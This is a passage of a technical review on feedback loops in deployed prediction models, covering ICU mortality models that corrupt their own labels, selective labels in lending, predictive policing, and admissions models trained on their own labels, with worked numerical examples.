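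If ten groups lie in the middle range, refitting on recorded labels has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stable points, one for each combination of flags. Refitting on target labels would have only one, with none of the ten groups flagged.

Chance alone can lead the model to the wrong stable point. Suppose the first training set contains only ten patients from the group with a true risk of 0.3. There is a 15% chance that five or more of them died, which would make the first model flag the group. A larger sample would normally correct this mistake, but here the hospital records about 580 deaths among the next thousand patients and becomes more confident in the flag.

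For other values of p, the lower end of the middle range is (0.5 − p)/(1 − p). This reaches zero at p = 0.5, so when p is 0.5 or higher, refitting never removes a false flag, however healthy the patients are.

The convergence theorem's guarantee of a single stable point doesn't apply here, because its sensitivity condition fails. For the group with a true risk of 0.3, a prediction of 0.499 leads to a recorded risk of 0.3, while a prediction of 0.501 leads to 0.58. An arbitrarily small change in the model can therefore move the data by a fixed amount, so no finite ε satisfies the condition. The garage foreman's figures had no such jump because they changed in proportion to the quote he relied on.

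Old records can help remove a wrong flag from a group. If a share c of the group's records date from before the model, its recorded risk is 0.3 + 0.28(1 − c), which is below 0.5 when c is more than about 29%. A hospital will therefore remove the flag only if it keeps its old records and refits while they still exceed that share.

### Simulations on intensive care records

In a 2022 study, Adam and colleagues tested error amplification on MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a Boston hospital. The version they used had about 31,000 intensive care stays. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998, using 48 features to predict death within 48 hours. For each later year, they used software to flip the labels of false alarms, refitted the models, and tested them on the following year's patients.

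Their main tests set p = 1, so every false alarm is recorded as a death, as if the model alone made all decisions. They present this as a worst case. It shows how far the process could go but doesn't estimate the damage in any real hospital, where p is usually unknown.

The threshold for raising an alarm mattered a great deal. Engineers often choose the threshold that maximizes the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deaths the model identifies. On these data, that threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.19, meaning the model flagged 19% of the patients who would survive. Adam and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the fewest false positives among those with acceptable initial performance, which gave a rate of 0.09.

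About 10% of patients in the data died. Among 1,000 patients, a false positive rate of 0.19 therefore mislabels 171 survivors as deaths, alongside 100 real deaths, while a rate of 0.09 mislabels 81. After 2002, both of the neural networks being compared had a higher average AUC at the lower rate. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

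They also compared two ways of halving the number of flipped labels. In one, the model had a false positive rate of 0.2, and a random half of the false alarms flipped the label. In the other, a higher threshold reduced the rate to 0.1, and every false alarm flipped the label. The first model deteriorated less. Raising the threshold removes only the false alarms with scores just above the old threshold, while leaving a random half of the labels unflipped keeps some correct labels among all kinds of flagged patients. Doctors who overrule half of the false alarms may therefore protect the data better than a stricter threshold.

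When false alarms were common (a false positive rate of 0.2), a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the flipped labels more closely. At a rate of 0.1 the difference was unclear, and with correct labels the network was better once it had enough data. Two standard constraints on the network, dropout (switching off random parts of it during training) and weight decay (penalizing large weights), slowed the deterioration considerably.

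This comparison may make logistic regression look better than it is, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. In the 2020 study, the AUC of a logistic regression stayed stable over 50 updates while its false positive rate kept rising. The researchers reset its threshold after every update to give a false positive rate of 0.2 on the available records, which included the flipped labels.

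This can happen when the hospital refits the model on only the latest records. If the first model flags 20 of 100 patients who would survive, and the hospital records all 20 as deaths, 80 recorded survivors remain. A new threshold that flags 20% of those 80 adds 16 false alarms to the original 20, so the model flags 36 of the next 100 such patients, and about 49 after another round. The hospital measures a false alarm rate of 20% among recorded survivors every time, and the ranking of patients never changes. In the researchers' tests, keeping the original threshold made the growth worse, presumably because refitting on flipped labels also raises the predicted risks.

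How often a hospital refits its model matters less than which records it trains the model on. In the 2022 study, when the model trained on all records so far, many small updates did no more harm than a few large ones. When it trained only on a window of recent records, frequent updates were significantly worse. The 2020 study also found that refitting on the past year alone was one of the worst strategies. Earlier researchers had recommended this strategy because it adapts fastest when a hospital changes its record system.

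Hospitals cannot escape the problem by never refitting. When the labels were correct, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) did much better if the researchers updated it every year than if they left it unchanged after 1997. The unchanged model did better when false alarms had flipped labels.

### Why common safeguards miss the problem

Many methods for finding mislabelled data look for cases that make a model worse. Leave-one-out validation refits the model without a case and checks whether its predictions on separate data improve. Data Shapley does this for many different subsets of the data and averages the results. In the 2022 study, both methods found randomly flipped labels in a data set on income more often than chance would. They were less successful with labels flipped by false alarms, and on a credit data set they did no better than chance. (Running them on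 the hospital data would have taken too much computation.)

This is probably because a randomly flipped label often contradicts the model's prediction, while a label flipped by a false alarm always agrees with it. Methods that flag surprising labels therefore catch few of the errors caused by false alarms.

Three other approaches slowed the deterioration on the hospital data. The first corrected for a known flip rate, much as the bank did for its clerks. The second gave less weight to cases that conflicted with a set of correct labels, but it also slowed learning when nothing was wrong. The third dropped every flagged patient from the new training data, and it was both the crudest and the most effective.

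Before using a model, hospitals often test it in a silent trial, in which it makes predictions for current patients but the staff don't see them. The trial measures accuracy against outcomes under usual care, which is the right target. It cannot detect error amplification, because nobody acts on the predictions and p is therefore zero. A model that passes can still begin to corrupt its training data on the first day of real use.

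Doctors' scepticism helps only if they have reliable information. In one of the 2020 simulations, doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate on old, uncorrupted records rose. This slowed the growth in false alarms for one type of model but failed for random forests, whose thresholds rose as they were refitted. The higher thresholds produced fewer false alarms on the old records, so the simulated doctors trusted the models more while the models performed worse on new patients.

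### Prognoses that make themselves true

Doctors faced this problem before they used machine learning. When a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors test for brain damage and may withdraw life support if the prognosis is poor. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy here. In a transformative one, the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. In an operative one, the patient would have had a poor outcome anyway, and the prognosis only determined how it came about. Both are recorded as deaths, and doctors usually cannot tell which kind occurred.

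Mertens and colleagues conclude that even correct prognoses of this sort provide no evidence that a test works. But if doctors continue treatment because a test wrongly predicted recovery, the patient's poor outcome reveals the error. The researchers worry that doctors who see only their overly optimistic mistakes will become more pessimistic over time.

Hidden errors can also pass from an old test to a new one. One established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation, has an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%. If it wrongly predicts a poor outcome and the patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, a new test that correctly predicted recovery will be counted as wrong. Engineers who calibrate the new test to the recorded outcomes will then build the old test's error into it. Researchers could use data from countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, although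 differences in care would complicate the comparison.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0% for such patients. ECMO technology might meanwhile have improved enough to save many of them, but the hospital's data would not show this.

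A model can be highly accurate after deployment and still harm patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that has given palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now wants to limit it to those with the best expected survival. Its model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiation, so withholding it shortens the patients' survival, as the model predicted.

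Suppose, in their example, that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Six-month survival is 60% for slow-growing tumours, with or without radiotherapy. For fast-growing tumours, it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. Under the new policy, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. But one in five patients with a fast-growing tumour dies within six months and would have lived longer with radiotherapy.

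Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a rise in AUC can mean either harm or benefit, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. They prove this for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They also show that a model whose predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment.

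The radiotherapy example also shows that a doctor could know patients' risk under usual care perfectly and still not know who would benefit from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend predicting each patient's outcome under specific treatments instead. This requires data from randomized trials, or strong assumptions about why past patients received the treatments they did.

### Correct alarms that look like mistakes

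Feedback can also make a correct prediction look wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A high-risk prediction leads to a follow-up visit that prevents the readmission. Adam and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of error amplification because the cases start with a correct prediction and need different remedies.

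Averted deaths also affect refitting differently from false alarms. Suppose alarms avert a share e of the deaths that would otherwise occur, and ignore false alarms. A flagged group with true risk r then has a recorded risk of r(1 − e). With e = 0.4, a flagged group with a true risk of 0.7 has a recorded risk of 0.42, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the next model doesn't flag it. Without alarms, its recorded risk returns to 0.7, and the model after that flags it again. The same happens to every group with a true risk between 0.5 and about 0.83. Refitting has no stable point for these groups, whereas it had too many with false alarms, and patients in serious danger get warnings only from every second model.

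If the hospital trains on all its records instead of only the newest, the predicted risk for this group stays close to the threshold of 0.5. The model then flags the group about 71% of the time, since 0.7 − 0.28 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

Researchers used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate the effect of retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). They held a mortality model's sensitivity, the share of deaths it catches, at 90%. After one retraining, the model lost 9 to 39 percent specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, as HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports. Using one model can also contaminate the data for another that a hospital builds later. A mortality model that the researchers built after introducing a kidney injury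 model lost 8 to 15 percent specificity.

Averted outcomes also distort the evaluation of a model that is never retrained. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) propose a correction that evaluates the model against the risk patients would have faced without it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 30 of them deteriorate, so that 30% of its alarms look correct. If the hospital knows that the alarms prevented another 20 deteriorations, it can correct that figure to 50%. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones, while the uncorrected share of correct alarms had a relative error of about 65%.

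Finding out that the number is 20 is difficult. Ansari and colleagues estimate the number from the effect of the treatment and from how much more often doctors use the treatment after the model is introduced. This works only if the hospital has recorded every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, which no one can verify from the data. Their method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alarms.

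### Retraining CHARTwatch

In October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts to decide whether to retrain the model. They surveyed the clinicians and reviewed the patients' charts to estimate how often an alert had prevented a deterioration. Clinicians had expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next, so the alerts they disagreed with probably changed little.

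The researchers then simulated retraining with alerts that prevented 10%, 30% or 50% of bad outcomes, of which 10% was closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, they estimate that each retraining would change the AUC by less than 2%, but that these changes accumulate. The formula for averted outcomes also suggests a small effect, because at e = 0.1 only groups with a true risk between 0.5 and about 0.56 would alternate between being flagged and not being flagged.

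These figures are much less alarming than the worst-case simulations, and they start from observations in a working hospital. They still depend on people's judgments about what would have happened without an alert, and they come from a single hospital, reported in a conference poster.

Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, because the alert might have prevented one. They report that this may reduce the contamination, but it could also introduce a larger error. Suppose 100 patients have alerts, 30 of them would deteriorate under usual care, and the alerts prevent 3 of those deteriorations. The hospital records 27, close to the true 30. Removing the 73 patients who did not deteriorate discards 3 wrong labels and 70 correct ones. Every remaining patient with an alert deteriorated, so a flexible model trained only on these records would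 predict a risk of 100% for this group and keep flagging it. Older records would weaken this effect, and the AUC might not reveal it.

Dropping every patient with an alert avoids this bias, because the choice of records then depends on the prediction and not on the outcome. But the hospital then learns nothing new about the patients it considers most at risk. To keep their records, it would have to find the 3 saved patients among the 73, and the alert may also influence a chart reviewer who knows about it.

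## Lenders who see repayment only for the applicants they accept

Lenders learn nothing new about the applicants they reject, even when all their recorded labels are correct. A hospital has the same problem when it drops flagged patients from its training data.

In each round of lending that Valdrighi and colleagues describe, the lender publishes a model θ, sees the features x of all applicants and scores each one. It accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold, and later learns whether each of them repaid (y = 1) or defaulted (y = 0). The simplest way to refit is to choose the model with the lowest average loss on the accepted applicants.

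When a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts, its model influences the training data in two ways. Applicants react to the model, and the model's predictions determine which applicants get labels. This selection can ruin refitting even when applicants don't react.

### A population that never reacts

In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending example, where refitting went to the wrong end of the permitted range, 90% of applicants have x = −1 and 10% have x = +1. All would repay a loan, whichever model the lender uses. The model has one parameter, θ, which lies between 0 and some maximum B. It predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The lender accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

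If the lender could see every label, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ)

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 when θ is 0 or more, the loss rises throughout the permitted range. The best model is therefore θ = 0, which is the target stable point.

Now suppose the lender deploys any θ above 0 and sees labels only for the applicants it accepts. These applicants all have x = +1 and repay, so the average loss is log(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ rises. The next model is therefore B, the upper end of the range, and every later refit returns B.

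With B = 3, the model predicts that 95% of the x = +1 applicants and 5% of the others will repay. The lender rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The model's average loss is about 0.05 on accepted applicants but 2.75 on all applicants, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0.

The target stable point is also stable under this kind of refitting. At θ = 0 every score is exactly 0, so the lender accepts everyone, sees every label and keeps its model. But a starting value even slightly above 0 leads to B in one round.

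The example depends on the model having the wrong form. It has one coefficient and no constant term, so raising the prediction for one type lowers it for the other. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that logistic regression needs no correction for selection if acceptance depends only on the recorded features. But the formula that fits accepted applicants must also hold for rejected ones, and a lender cannot check this without the rejected applicants' labels.

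Acceptance may also depend on something outside the recorded features. Kozodoi and colleagues mention loan officers who overrule a good score because of a court judgment for unpaid debt. Suppose 100 applicants have identical recorded features. Twenty have such a judgment, and half of these would default, while 4 of the other 80 would. If an officer rejects the twenty, the lender observes a default rate of 5% among the 80 it accepts, although the rate for all 100 would be 14%. A model that learns the 5% rate will underestimate defaults if the lender later accepts applicants on the model's score alone.

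### Why the lender's own records cannot expose the error

In the two-type example, the settled model predicts that accepted applicants will repay, and they do. In a second population, where every applicant with x = −1 would default, rejecting those applicants would be the right policy. But the lender's file would contain the same features and the same repayments by accepted applicants, so the lender could not use it to tell the two populations apart.

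Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove a more general result about fixed thresholds. Suppose the current rule rejects a group that would be profitable. This group adds nothing to profit measured on accepted applicants, so at least one rule with the highest measured profit still rejects it. That rule is worse than the best possible rule, but the lender has no reason in the data to avoid it.

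Testing a model on accepted applicants also makes it look better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues could check this because they had rare data from a micro-lender that had approved some loans at random. They found that tests on previously accepted clients gave misleading results about methods for correcting selection. They also found that reject inference, which fills in the missing labels with estimates, had only modest potential to improve predictions, and that correcting the evaluation helped more. Their evaluation method averages a model's performance over plausible labels for the rejected applicants, and they estimate that using it to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%. The method depends on prior knowledge of how often rejected applicants would default.

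Filling in missing labels carelessly can be worse than leaving them out. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) study a bank that blocks online applications for new accounts when its model suspects fraud. The bank never learns whether a blocked application was fraudulent, and they report that it is common to train later models as if all of them were. Each honest applicant who is blocked then gets a wrong label that agrees with the model, like the hospital's false alarms. In their simulation, which used over 500,000 real applications, the bank set its threshold so that, according to its records, it blocked 5% of honest applicants. Over four rounds of training, the share of honest older applicants who were actually blocked rose from 8% to 30%.

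### Refitting against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a four-step method that uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender knows, and assumes the worst about whatever else about them it doesn't know.

1. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability of repayment. If it knows nothing, it uses 0 and 1.
2. It computes a worst-case loss. If an applicant would repay with probability α, the model's average loss is ℓ₀ + αΔ, where ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant defaults and Δ is the difference that repayment would make. This is a straight line in α, so its highest value lies at l or u. The lender replaces the larger of lΔ and uΔ with log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)), which is always slightly larger but has no kink and keeps the loss strongly convex.
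3. It refits the model on all applicants, using the ordinary loss for those it accepted and the worst-case loss for those it rejected.
4. It narrows the bounds using past loans. This step assumes that the probability of repayment changes by at most L per unit of distance between applicants' features.

For example, let L = 0.15. If past borrowers at a distance of 2 from a rejected applicant repaid 70% of the time, the applicant's probability of repayment is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If borrowers at a distance of 1 on the other side repaid 50% of the time, the applicant's probability is at most 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. As earlier models accept applicants from more of the feature space, the nearest borrower gets closer and the bounds can only tighten. This version of step 4 also assumes that the model does not change the repayment probability of a person with given features. If it does, the bounds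 must widen with the difference between the old and new models.

In the two-type example, the method works surprisingly well even with bounds of 0 and 1. From any θ above 0, the refit goes to log(10/9), or about 0.105, instead of B. But the lender still rejects every applicant with x = −1, because the model puts their chance of repaying at 47%, below the 50% cut-off. The lender therefore makes the wrong decision for nine applicants in ten, even though the model is close to the target stable point.

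Step 4 corrects this. The two types are 2 apart and the accepted type always repays, so with L = 0.15, the rejected type must repay at least 70% of the time. The refit then goes to θ = 0, and the lender accepts everyone. The same happens for any L up to about 0.44.

If refitting on all labels is a contraction, the method guarantees the same limit as in the garage, κ/(1 − η), on the distance from the target stable point. Here κ is the largest possible gap between a refit with this method and a refit on all labels. For the loss in this example,

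κ ≤ (R/γ) × average of (u − l)

where R is the greatest length of a feature vector, γ is the curvature of the loss, and accepted applicants count as zero in the average. The gap is therefore small if the lender rejects few applicants or has narrow bounds for them.

Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that the models converge. The bounds l and u can jump between applicants with similar features, so the worst-case loss may violate the smoothness condition of the convergence theorem. The distance guarantee can also be too weak to help. In the two-type example with B = 3 and bounds of 0 and 1, it limits the distance to about 20, but the whole range is only 3. The guarantee also assumes that the lender knows the average losses exactly, so it doesn't cover errors from finite samples.

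### The lending simulation

To test the method, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender using FICO data on the credit scores and repayment rates of Black and white borrowers. After each deployment, credit scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others. The changes were larger for applicants the model rated more likely to repay. The lender's loss function included a penalty for differences in average score between the two groups. They ran the simulation with ten random seeds, each for 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants.

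The lender was given the correct constant, L = 0.15. The bounds on rejected applicants' repayment probabilities soon narrowed to a width of about 0.1 and ended at 0.08, running from 0.16 to 0.24 on average. The final model was on average 0.212 from the target stable point, which was approximated by refitting on all labels for 400 rounds. The method also appeared to settle, since the increase in loss caused by the population's reaction to each new model fell below 0.0001, even when the strength of that reaction was tripled.

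Refitting on accepted applicants alone ended further from the target stable point. A method that trained on the last three rounds performed almost the same, because past thresholds had rejected mostly the same people. A doubly robust estimator, which combines predicted labels with weights based on each applicant's chance of acceptance, diverged. Such estimators need everyone to have some chance of acceptance, and a fixed threshold gives many applicants none. The best alternative repeatedly filled in the missing labels and refitted the model. In the runs with stronger reactions, it matched the loss of refitting on all labels, although its model was further from the target stable point than the robust method's model.

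The researchers then gave the lender the wrong constant.

| Constant L used | Error in L | Final distance from target stable point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | −50% | 0.159 |
| 0.1125 | −25% | 0.187 |
| 0.15 | none | 0.212 |
| 0.1875 | +25% | 0.241 |
| 0.225 | +50% | 0.282 |

Assuming too small a constant L brought the models closer to the target. A smaller L narrows the bounds, which makes the loss less pessimistic, and in this population the bounds apparently still held for most applicants. A lender can't count on that, and the guarantee fails once the true probability lies outside the bounds. The average loss after deployment was 0.336 in all five cases, so the differences in distance hardly affected the quality of the predictions.

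The simulation suits the method in one respect, because repayment rates in the FICO data vary gradually with credit score and the researchers interpolated between them. Repayment by borrowers just above the threshold is therefore very informative about applicants just below it. Features such as a recent bankruptcy might change the risk more abruptly.

### What random acceptance buys

The lender cannot learn L from the applicants it accepts, because two repayment curves may agree for everyone above the threshold while one of them drops sharply just below it. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that experts might supply a cautious upper limit on L, or that the lender could accept some applicants at random and estimate L from their repayments.

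They tried the second option, assuming that repayment follows a logistic curve and using the upper end of a 95% confidence range as a cautious estimate. With 200 random acceptances, the average estimate was 0.457, about three times the true value of 0.15. It fell to 0.331 with 1,000, 0.287 with 2,000 (just 2% of the applicants in one round) and 0.207 with 10,000. Using the estimate of 0.287 increased the final distance from 0.212 to 0.363 but raised the average loss by only 0.001. The repayment curve in the simulation is not logistic, so the confidence range is only a rough guide.

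A lender can also use randomly accepted applicants directly to refit its model, if it weights them correctly. Suppose the lender in the two-type example has 1,000 applicants and accepts 1% of those it would otherwise reject. It then has repayment data on 100 applicants with x = +1 and 9 with x = −1. All 109 repaid. If the lender weights them equally, the next model is θ = 2.41, still close to the maximum of 3. But each of the nine represents 100 applicants, and if the lender counts each one 100 times, it recovers the original proportions of 900 to 100 and the next model is θ = 0. This weighting also magnifies chance variation, because one unusual borrower among the nine counts as 100.

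This remedy makes no assumption about the shape of the repayment curve. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore argue that lenders should replace fixed thresholds with rules that give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, similarly concludes that in a simplified problem without features, the lender can learn the best policy if its existing policy includes random exploration.

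The drawback is the cost of the loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that a random sample must include high-risk applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. Suppose a repaid loan earns 50 dollars, a default loses 50, and rejected applicants repay 20% of the time, about the rate in the simulation. Each random loan to such an applicant then loses 30 dollars on average, so 1,000 of them lose as much as 600 repaid loans earn, even if the lender finds that its threshold was right.

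### Applicants who adjust their features to get accepted

A lender that learns only from accepted applicants has a further difficulty if people change their features to be accepted. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023) study this case in *Strategic Apple Tasting*. In their model, applicants can move their features by at most δ, and they move no further than they need to. A loan's expected payoff is a linear function of the applicant's original features, which the lender doesn't see.

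Harris and colleagues' main algorithm accepts the first few applicants unconditionally, so those applicants have no reason to alter their features. It then raises the threshold enough that nobody below the intended cut-off can reach the new threshold. Applicants exactly on the new threshold may have altered their features to get there, but those strictly above it had no need to, so the algorithm refits only on those strictly above. This precaution is necessary because, as Harris and colleagues show, an ordinary regression does not converge to the correct payoff function if a constant fraction of applicants have altered their features.

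They measure success by regret, the total payoff the lender loses compared with the best fixed policy for truthful applicants. With T applicants, regret grows in proportion to √T, so the average loss per applicant shrinks toward zero. But the bound on regret includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 features and δ = 0.5, one part of this factor is about 1,000. So when there are fewer applicants, they propose accepting everyone for a while and then fixing a policy. Regret then grows faster, as T^(2/3), but without the exponential factor.

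Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, add errors in the labels. In their model, a flat boundary in the feature space separates good from bad applicants, and the rate of wrong labels depends on the features but stays within a limit. The lender sees these labels only for applicants it classifies as good. Zhao, Mao and Liang prove that their algorithm's classifiers converge to the one a lender with full knowledge would choose, and that its regret is also of order √T.

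These results don't contradict the two-type example, because both papers assume that the lender knows the general form of the relationship between features and outcomes. If payoffs are linear, the lender can learn the line from a sufficiently varied group of accepted applicants and apply it to rejected ones. Harris and colleagues also assume that applicants vary enough for this to work. Without such assumptions, accepted applicants give no information about rejected ones.

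### Patrols that record crime where they are sent

Police departments can create the same gap in their data. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, and the officers then record the crimes they find there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the department draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

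If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%. Almost all recorded crimes then come from B, so anyone relying on the records would think almost all the city's crime happens there, even though every recorded crime is real.

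The error arises because the department counts crimes without allowing for how often it looked. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding a share of each area's records equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose officers spend 900 days in A and 100 in B, and find a crime on 20% of days in each. They record 180 crimes in A and 20 in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves 18 for each area, which matches the equal crime rates. On average, this has the same effect as giving records less weight the more often their area is patrolled, much as the lender gave extra weight to its rare random loans. The correction requires some patrols in every area. A lender with a fixed threshold can't use it because it has no labels from applicants below the threshold.

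Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where officers go, reduces the distortion but does not remove it. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two parts of Oakland, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. With only officers' discoveries as data, it received all of them. With equal weight on discoveries and residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60%. Their correction brought the urn model close to the right share in both cases. When they applied it to the records they fed into PredPol, a commercial policing program, the program's predictions fluctuated noisily around the right share.

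All of this assumes that officers and residents record crime at rates that match the true ones. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and warn that their solutions might then fail. Suppose two areas have equal crime rates, but officers write up every offence they see in the first and only half in the second. Even after correcting for patrols, crime would look twice as common in the first area.

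## College admissions with biased and model-made labels

An institution that can't check every case may let its current model label the rest. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study what happens when people also adapt to that model. Their main example is a college that refits its admissions model every year. Earlier research on refitting with applicants who adapt assumed that each round brings correct labels, and Xie and Zhang drop this assumption.

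Each year, the college adds two kinds of cases to its training data. Human evaluators label K people as qualified or unqualified, and their labels may be systematically biased. The latest model labels N recent applicants as qualified if it accepts them and unqualified if it rejects them. The college then fits the next model to all its data so far. Human judgments are expensive, so N is usually much larger than K.

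Applicants know the previous year's model and change their features if getting in is worth the effort. Xie and Zhang assume that these changes are real improvements, so a student who works for a better grade also becomes more likely to be qualified. The chance that someone with given features is qualified therefore never changes. With correct labels and a flexible enough model, refitting would return the same model, the target stable point, every year, however much applicants adapted.

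### One round with ten cases

Xie and Zhang illustrate one round with a training set of four cases, two of them labelled qualified, so the positive share is 0.5. Four applicants then adapt to the model. Afterwards only three are qualified, but all four meet the model's threshold, so the model labels all four qualified. The evaluators add one qualified and one unqualified case. The new training set has ten cases, of which 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 are positive, a share of 0.7.

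With correct labels, the share would have been 0.6. Half of the rise is therefore real improvement, and the other half comes from the one applicant the model mislabelled. The next model is trained on these data and accepts more people, so the following year's applicants have a lower threshold to aim for.

### Why the threshold keeps falling

According to Xie and Zhang's theorems, the acceptance rate rises every year and approaches 1 if K/N is small enough. Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are qualified can fall.

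A simpler example shows how this happens. Suppose applicants to a college have grades spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant with grade x is qualified with probability x. The college accepts everyone whose predicted probability is at least 0.5, and applicants will raise their grade by up to 0.2 to get in. The model predicts x + c, and each year the college refits only the constant c by minimizing squared error on that year's data. With correct labels, c is 0 and the threshold is a grade of 0.5.

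At that threshold, the 20% of applicants with grades between 0.3 and 0.5 raise them to 0.5. The college accepts 70% of applicants, but the average grade, and with it the qualified share, rises only from 50% to 52%. Since the model labels 70% as qualified, fitting c to its labels alone gives 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18, and the threshold falls to 0.32. Starting from another value of c, the same calculation again adds 0.18, as long as some applicants still can't reach the threshold. If the evaluators' labels are too high by b on average, then

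next c = (N(c + 0.18) + Kb)/(N + K)

and refitting settles at c = b + 0.18 × N/K. Once the threshold is 0.2 or lower, everyone can reach it and the college accepts all applicants. With unbiased evaluators (b = 0), the results are as follows.

| K/N | Settled threshold | Accepted | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 0.50 | 70% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 79% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 88% | 52% |
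| 0.05 | 0.02 | 100% | 50% |

This college ends up accepting everyone if K/N is 0.6 or less. Xie and Zhang don't give a general formula for the cut-off. They argue from the two extreme cases, in which the college adds no human labels or only human labels, that a cut-off exists.

The last row also shows why the qualified share can fall. When almost any grade is good enough, hardly anyone has a reason to improve, and the share returns to 50%, its value without adaptation. Xie and Zhang prove that the qualified share never rises after applicants first adapt if the cumulative distribution of features and the probability of being qualified are both convex in the region that the first model rejects. Roughly, as features get closer to the threshold, applicants become no rarer and the benefit of a small improvement does not shrink. Lowering the threshold then leaves fewer people within reach of it,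 and each of them gains less.

### Which assumptions produce the drift

The theorem about rising acceptance assumes the evaluators label people who have not yet adapted to the model. This keeps the share of positive human labels constant from year to year. A college's own files come from applicants who have adapted, so Xie and Zhang suggest the college could ask outside experts to label records of students in general, including some who never applied.

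If the evaluators label adapted applicants instead, they will call at least as many of them qualified. Xie and Zhang show that the acceptance rate is then at least as high every year and still approaches 1 when K/N is small enough, but it no longer has to rise every year. They also assume that the evaluators' standards never change, which excludes evaluators who defer to the model.

The proof also assumes that the model is flexible enough to match the share of positive labels at every combination of features. Taken literally, this assumption would stop the drift, which leaves a gap in the proof. Among people with a grade of 0.45, unbiased evaluators label 45% as qualified. The model rejects anyone with that grade, so it adds only negative labels, and the positive share at that grade can never reach 0.5. The threshold would stay where the first human labels put it. According to the proof,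 positive labels become more common in the data as a whole, but this doesn't imply that they become a majority at any grade below the threshold.

The one-constant model drifts because it has to spread the surplus of positive labels at the threshold across all grades. Logistic regression, which Xie and Zhang use in their experiments, is restricted in a similar way, so their experiments are better evidence for the drift than their proof is.

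The results also depend on applicants really improving. If they only learned to look better, applicants at the threshold would be less qualified than their features suggest, and even refitting on correct labels would change the model. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) notes that earlier long-run studies assume either improvement or gaming, and models both together.

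### Strict evaluators offset the drift for a while

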